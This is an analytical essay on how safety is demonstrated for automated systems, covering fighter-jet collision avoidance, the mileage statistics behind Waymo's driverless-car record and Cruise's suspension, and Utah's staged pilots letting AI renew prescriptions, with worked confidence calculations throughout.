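By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system pulled the plane up while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover.

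An intervention counts as a save only if the aircraft would have crashed without it. That is fairly clear when the pilot is unconscious, but an alert pilot might have pulled up a fraction of a second later. A complete record would also include needless takeovers and crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, ten saves are strong evidence of benefit if most resembled the Arizona case.

### How pilots came to trust it

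Test pilots had to trust the system before it reached ordinary squadrons. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that their trust depended on the system not taking over needlessly, on manoeuvres similar to those a pilot would choose, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. The second requirement, 'do not impede', therefore mattered for acceptance as well as for safety.

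For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year of service. The pilots generally trusted Auto GCAS but stayed somewhat sceptical. News of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. They were more forgiving than the participants in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, who often abandoned a better model after seeing it err. One likely reason is that a pilot gives up very little by leaving Auto GCAS on, whereas those participants had to give up their own forecasts altogether.

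Trust based on stories of saves can still be poorly matched to a system's reliability, because a rescue doesn't show how often the system fails. The interviews also raised the possibility that a cockpit cue warning of an imminent takeover could change how pilots flew. If pilots used the cue to judge how low they could safely go, they would be relying in ordinary flying on a system its designers intended only as a last resort.

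## Driverless cars and the miles needed to show safety

Regulators can judge an engine by its shutdowns because shutdowns happen often enough to count. The failures that matter most for driverless cars are deaths, which are so rare per mile that even a dangerous fleet could drive for years without causing one.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were at least as safe as people. They started with US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is a chance of 0.0000000109 in any one mile. If each mile is an independent trial, the rule of three gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more dangerous than this:

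n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and in 2016 no company was known to have that many cars. By March 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover the same distance in about 16 months. But Waymo drives those miles as a working taxi service, so it gathers the evidence after it has been allowed to operate. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds that test drives alone can't establish safety before release.

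A fleet needs 275 million miles only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. It takes even longer to show a modest improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it was safer. Their formula is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

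where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The gap between the two rates is squared, so a much safer fleet can prove itself far sooner.

The formula is unreliable when the fleet is much safer than people, because it assumes the number of deaths follows a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) notes that this is inaccurate for low crash numbers, and Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only for more than 30 failures. For a fleet 80% safer than people, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

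The human death rate is also open to dispute. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the miles needed would be between 214 and 272 million. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes adds about 9% to the miles needed.

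The choice of roads probably matters more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that the 2013 death rate on rural local roads was 6.6 times the rate on urban interstates. A taxi fleet that stays in cities could therefore beat the national average without driving any better than other drivers in those cities. A fair comparison would use the lower death rate on city streets, and the fleet would then need more miles to show that it was safer.

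### Counting injuries and airbags

Showing safety on less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's first calculation gives 3.9 million miles. For reported crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, it gives 1.6 million.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested judging driverless cars by their crashes. He argued that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, stop many crashes from becoming fatal. In a reply, Thomas (2016) added the condition that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

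The reasoning depends on a simple identity:

deaths per mile = injury crashes per mile × deaths per injury crash

Injury records measure how often a fleet has injury crashes, but not how deadly those crashes are. Inferring deaths from them therefore requires assuming that the fleet's injury crashes aren't much deadlier than human drivers'. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes will still cause fewer deaths unless those crashes are more than about 5.6 times as deadly.

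That is a wide margin, but a rare and severe fault could outweigh it. A car might avoid nearly every minor collision but, once in 50 million miles, fail to detect a lorry across the road and kill someone. Its injury record would look excellent, even though its death rate would be nearly twice the human rate in 2013. Injury figures are therefore good evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about unusual failures at high speed.

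### Waymo's record

Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The results include crashes that were someone else's fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
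|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts. Chance has little effect on the figures for human drivers, because they are based on so many miles, but the intervals don't account for any mistakes in how Waymo made the comparison.

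The biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 2 that involved no other vehicle, compared with 72. Its 88 rear-end injury crashes were only 48% fewer than expected and make up almost half of its injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of these. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

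Waymo hasn't published a separate analysis of deaths because, it says, it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is now almost 275 million miles. Those miles include a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, the company would need to drive 4 million miles a week for about another year and a half to have a good chance of showing that its rate is lower.

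### The human drivers in the comparison

Waymo takes its crash rates for human drivers from police reports of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It then adjusts them for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles on a city's quiet streets and 8 downtown. If residents do 80% of their driving on quiet streets, their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.8. If the fleet has 4 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is higher than the city's average but lower than that of people driving on the same mix of streets.

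The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen, and it doesn't account for the time of day. Waymo also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo used the estimate to claim in a September 2026 statement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. "At least" is too strong, since the number would fall to roughly 510 if no injury crashes had gone unreported.

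A comparison can also understate how often human drivers crash. The US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles. But a crash usually involves more than one vehicle, and vehicles were involved in crashes at a rate of 3.3 per million miles. A driverless car's record includes every crash it is in, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts each crash once, so it sets a stricter standard than human drivers meet.

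Deciding which drivers to compare the cars with is harder. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because they are part of the traffic its cars would replace. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo knows of no public data on taxi drivers that would allow one. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used a tougher benchmark of drivers of new cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

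### Who did the counting

Waymo's own researchers developed most of the methods and did the main comparisons. They published two of the comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports the first result as an 80% reduction in injury crashes, close to the latest figure. That paper compares the mix of crash types without using mileage data, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's.

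Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did the most useful outside check. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

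IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives results by city, which differ from Waymo's:

| City | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin sample in the IIHS study was small. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. The choice of outcome may explain part of it, since IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes in the four cities combined. Teoh and colleagues also used mileage for whole regions, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same parts of the city. If Waymo's cars spent most of their time on San Francisco's busiest streets, the regional comparison would make them look worse than they are.

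Two teams using different methods have found a large reduction in injuries, which is strong evidence of a safety benefit in the kind of driving Waymo did. But the IIHS study isn't fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily.

### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must usually stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

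Waymo updated its software and in December 2025 filed a recall over a fault that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

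Crash statistics couldn't have revealed this fault because it hadn't caused any crashes. Suppose one illegal pass in a thousand injures a child. The 25 recorded violations would then add an average of 0.025 injuries to a record that already contains about 183 injury crashes. Other people found the fault because they were watching for this specific behaviour.

How safely a driverless car handles stopped school buses should be measured by how often it fails to stop when it meets one, not by miles driven. Even millions of miles driven when no school buses are out, such as on summer evenings, would add no evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

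On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update had adequately fixed the school bus violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA hasn't published the total and that the query isn't a finding against the company.

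The update may still have helped. Waymo was driving more miles after it than before, so most incidents could have come after the update even if the rate per encounter had fallen. Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and the police can cite a car only if someone sees the violation. A count of encounters with stopped buses would show much more clearly whether the fix worked.

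Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated tens of millions of times a year in the United States, based on counts by bus drivers. Waymo's cars may well do it less often, but they all run similar software, so the same mistake can recur in several cities until engineers correct it.

### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Proving that failures are very rare was a problem before driverless cars. In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that testing could not establish claims that safety-critical aircraft software would fail less than once in a billion hours.

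Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After the system has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. If it has worked for 1,000 hours, the chance that it will work for another 1,000 is one half. To be even 50% confident of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, this would still take about 114 years.

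Driverless cars have an easier target than aircraft. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human driving at 25 miles an hour leads to about one death every 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate set by the aircraft standard. A large fleet can therefore collect meaningful evidence, but mostly after it is already on the road.

Littlewood and Strigini's result means that strong confidence can be justified earlier only if there are good reasons for it before the test begins. An engineer might point to the design, simulations and trials on closed tracks. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

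### Combining earlier evidence with miles driven

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence with a driving record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one limited claim about the death rate, and everything else is filled in the way least favourable to the car. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem in 2020.

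Suppose that, before the car drives on public roads, engineers can defend a 90% probability that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. They want to be 95% sure that it is no worse than the human rate. In the least favourable case that fits their claim, there is a 90% probability that the car's death rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% probability that it is just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

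Now let the fleet drive 76 million miles without a death. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would manage this 92% of the time, and one just above the human rate would manage it 44% of the time. The probability that the car is the safer one is then

(0.90 × 0.92) / (0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.44) ≈ 95%

So 76 million miles are enough, instead of 275 million. In general, if θ is the earlier confidence, ε is the low death rate it refers to and p is the human rate, the miles needed for 95% confidence are

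n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

With ε at a tenth of p, the answer depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that a car is safe needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's method requires. The requirements differ because she is estimating the probability that the car is safe, while their method calculates how unlikely a clean record would be if the car were unsafe.

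The method is useful because it makes the assumption visible. If the engineers were overconfident and should have started at 50%, the same 76 million miles would justify only 68% confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message by one of the researchers behind this work, defends the approach by arguing that nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence one can justify beforehand. A company has an incentive to overstate that confidence, so someone else should set it. The formula above applies only to a record with no deaths, and a single death would require a new calculation with further assumptions.

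### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. The company pools the miles because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it points out that recent versions account for most of them.

Suppose a company like Waymo drove 4 million miles a week and replaced its software every four weeks, so that each version drove 16 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, each version would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 60 at the human rate. A version that was no safer than human drivers would stand out within a week or two. But one with 30% more injury crashes than its predecessor would have about 14, which could easily be bad luck. And a version with the human death rate would probably cause no deaths before it was replaced.

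No version could therefore earn a long record of its own. Throwing away the old miles would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but giving them full credit would assume that no update ever makes things worse. A cautious assessor can put a number on the difference. If she is 95% sure that the old version is safe enough and 99% sure that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 94% sure of the new one. After ten such updates without any new evidence, the guarantee falls to 85%. (Companies that replace AI models every few months face a similar problem.)

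In Waymo's pooled record, the reduction in injury crashes was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and is 82% over 271.3 million, so the company's process for approving new software versions has worked well on average. That is a good reason to expect the next ordinary update to be safe, but a weaker one when the change is large, as Boeing's approval of MCAS showed.

The same question arises when the cars drive somewhere new. Analysts warn that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. In Atlanta, the newest area, Waymo reports no serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, or 100% fewer than human drivers. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Most of the evidence that Waymo is safe in Atlanta therefore still comes from other cities.

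### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California requires companies to earn permission in three stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test its cars with a trained safety driver, then without one, and finally lets it offer the cars to the public. A driverless-taxi company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares.

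Under revised rules that the DMV published in 2025, a company must log at least 50,000 test miles with an ordinary car, or 500,000 with a heavy truck, at each testing stage before moving to the next. These minimums can only screen out very bad systems. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show that a car has fewer than 60 crashes per million miles, a limit about 18 times human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. The decision to remove the safety driver therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence.

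Regulators can also withdraw permission, as they did with Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. In August 2023, the utilities commission allowed Cruise to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and began pulling the car over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

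Pulling over after a collision is normally the safe thing to do, so thousands of successful stops would have revealed little about this danger. As with the school buses, the software followed a routine in a situation where that routine was wrong.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing, but still let it test with safety drivers. The department ruled that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis.

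The DMV's response was much broader than the FAA's restriction on the Boeing 787, which applied only to certain engines and long routes. This was reasonable, because a narrow restriction works when the regulator knows what has gone wrong and trusts the company's account of it. The DMV could no longer rely on Cruise's account.

Regulators still get much of their evidence from the companies they supervise. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile.

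## Utah's staged permission for AI to renew prescriptions

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which the state announced in January 2026, reduces human supervision in steps, much as California's permits do for driverless cars. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

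### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Despite the title, this is the version that the state and the company signed in October 2025. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on a list of about 190, which includes blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners.

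A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software matches her name to the prescription and searches Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, for a newer prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI. The software must pass the request to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the dose has changed. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

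To let the company's AI renew prescriptions, Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company, or to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided. Patients keep their right to sue. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

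### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts of the phases differ from the signed text. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today the same thing, in an email quoted by Awesome Capital (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so practice may now differ from the signed text. But in April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response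 to Board Concerns* (2026) still described phase two as clinician review of each prescription soon after it goes out.

The drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With only 250 patients in total, a small class would get hardly any testing. If 4% of the patients took blood thinners, phase one would include ten of them, and ten renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. In phase two, checking 10% of cases would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. Finding no errors would then be compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, instead of 0.3%.

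The signed plan also doesn't set the scores Doctronic needs to pass, though it lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often the AI approves a request. Aviation regulators, by contrast, told engine makers the maximum allowed shutdown rate in advance. Utah wrote in April that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

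In phase three, reviewers would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in two of them. A 5% sample would include one of those errors about every ten months, and reviewers would still have to notice it. Patients and pharmacists might report a problem sooner, but only if they connected it with the renewal.

### Pass marks for Legion Health

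Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set pass marks for the AI. It covers maintenance drugs for mental health, such as SSRI antidepressants. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI can't change doses or renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must call in a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%.

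More than 98% of 250 means at most four disagreements, since five would leave exactly 98%. If doctors disagree with a share d of the decisions, and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is

Σ C(250, k) · d^k · (1 − d)^(250 − k), added up from k = 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 250. The second test works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

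| True agreement rate | Passes first test | Passes second test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | almost never | almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The second test is much better at separating good systems from mediocre ones, but it takes place after the prescriptions have gone out. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% has a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where a doctor would have questioned about 20 of every 1,000 renewals it issued. The state could reduce the number of questionable renewals by ending the test at the tenth disagreement, when the system can no longer pass. This system would reach that point after about 500 requests on average.

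Neither test provides much evidence about rare, serious errors. If 250 renewals contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. The pass mark also counts every disagreement equally, so a system could pass with four dangerous mistakes and fail with five trivial ones.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those requests. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate.

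The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor without recommending renewal, and doctors judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Here is what the percentages would mean for 1,000 requests:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
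| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The pilot was still in phase one in August, so it had probably covered no more than a few hundred cases. If the AI had recommended renewal in 180 of 250 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%.

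*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post about the results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% and says the review "looks very reasonable". But that figure favors the AI, because a second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, while nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had accepted. If each doctor questioned 9% of renewals at random, at least one of two doctors would approve 99.2% of them, but both would approve only 82.8%.

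But when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor did too in about a third of cases, far more than the 9% expected by chance. Some of those files probably did lack something important. In phase two, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. At the rates from the first five months, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI approved would be ones that both doctors questioned, or about 90 if one doctor's doubt is enough to count.

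The state has a more favourable reading. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. A fair test of that claim would require second doctors to review some accepted renewals as well as the questioned ones. If the claim is true, and doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, Legion's pass marks are badly chosen, because a doctor in the AI's place would have almost no chance of agreeing with a colleague on more than 98% of 250 cases.

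Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on, since Legion's list is much narrower. But a pass mark higher than the rate at which two careful doctors can agree would pressure reviewers to approve renewals they doubt. Counting only objections that a second doctor shares would help less than it seems, because a system with Doctronic's 97% would still fail 87% of the time. A separate limit for disagreements that could cause serious harm would be better. Utah already has most of what it needs for this, because Doctronic grades its disagreements by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that, after about three months, Doctronic had graded none above "minor-to-moderate".

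### What the reviewing doctors could judge

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the pilot moves to the next phase. They questioned one recommendation in eleven, so they didn't simply approve everything. But their finding that many escalations were unnecessary favors the company, which has an interest in approving more renewals. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should include checking Doctronic's reported data.

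Reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, a larger problem that employing outside doctors wouldn't fix. If a patient forgets to mention that she has developed kidney disease, the AI and the doctor may both see nothing wrong in her file and agree to renew. Minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026) show that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern in May.

A full medical record would reveal some of these cases. In a memorandum that month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed what Surescripts can miss, including recent kidney tests, hospital discharge notes and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. But the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring records could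 exclude many of the people the service might help most.

The memorandum also points out that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor, but the office concedes that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions Doctronic handles, and that a pharmacist may know the patient.

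Regardless of what patients must share to get a renewal, the evaluators could obtain full records for a random sample of patients who consent. They could then use those records to blindly audit renewals by both the AI and ordinary clinics, which would show how often each misses something in the record.

Patients' health is harder to track. At three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is reassuring about sudden, obvious harm, but Doctronic only has to report the harms it learns of, and a patient who collapses from low blood pressure may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the company. The signed plan includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes, which in a 12-month pilot could come too late to affect any decision about the phases.

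The benefits were also unproven at that point, because the state had left most measures of them for later phases. They could be large, since the memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. But showing that faster renewals lead people to take their drugs more reliably would require a comparison with similar patients elsewhere. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", which shows that patients find the service convenient.

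### Changing the system during its trial

Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to escalations that doctors found overly cautious. Learning from the trial in this way is sensible, but the tuned system will make different decisions from the one that produced the trial's results.

How much the results change depends on how well the tuning works. In the table for 1,000 requests, doctors thought 87 of the 280 escalations were unnecessary. If the company tuned the system to approve only those 87, the first doctor's agreement with recommended renewals would rise from 91% to 92%. If the system instead approved a random half of the escalated cases, it would add 140 renewals, but doctors would object to about 97 of them, and agreement would fall to 81%.

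A company that needs a high agreement rate can also reach it by making its system escalate all but the easiest cases, without improving the system's judgement. Agreement and approval rates therefore have to be read together. Too much caution makes patients wait and takes up doctors' time, but this is usually much less harmful than a dangerous renewal. In its data sheet, the state called the caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and added that officials were in no hurry to reduce it.

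The agreement describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which implies regular changes to the system. It would be safer to use one group of cases to improve the system, then freeze that version and test it on a new group before doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. Phase one covers only 250 patients, so a company that changes its software halfway through has at most 125 patients as evidence for the version it wants to release.

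### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check that the drug still works. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system.

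The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor still had to approve every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It said the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It also objected to the board's procedure, saying such letters may come only from public meetings.

The state was right that there was little reason for an emergency suspension while doctors approved every renewal beforehand, but this answers only part of the board's objection. The board was worried about refills without reassessment by a clinician, and phases two and three are designed to issue renewals before a clinician has looked at them. The signed plan also gives no numbers for its benchmarks, which weakens the promise to act if they are missed.

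The board's argument also has a gap, because the board describes how a renewal ought to work, while the memorandum describes busy clinics where a doctor may barely look at the file. If the board wants the AI to meet the higher standard, it needs evidence that patients currently receive that standard, or a reason to demand more of a machine. One good reason is that a flaw in one system can affect thousands of patients in the same way.

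At a public meeting in May, the board unanimously ratified its letter and voted to meet with the AI office about regulating such pilots. The state's AI director, Zach Boyd, later said that his office and the board had formed a joint working group. Other doctors' groups also objected. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

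### Tighter rules for riskier drugs

After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state's slides later showed that one drug had been removed, presumably flecainide.

For two blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the office wanted Doctronic to ask before every refill about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned operations. Patients who answered "yes" to any question would be referred to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would need to see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician review twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can upset the body's salt balance, the office proposed a blood test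 within 30 days of the first refill.

Setting rules drug by drug makes sense, because a missed problem with a blood thinner can be far more dangerous than one with an allergy tablet. But the proposals undermine the memorandum's argument against compulsory records, which relies on the claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum then requires current laboratory results for several drugs still on the list.

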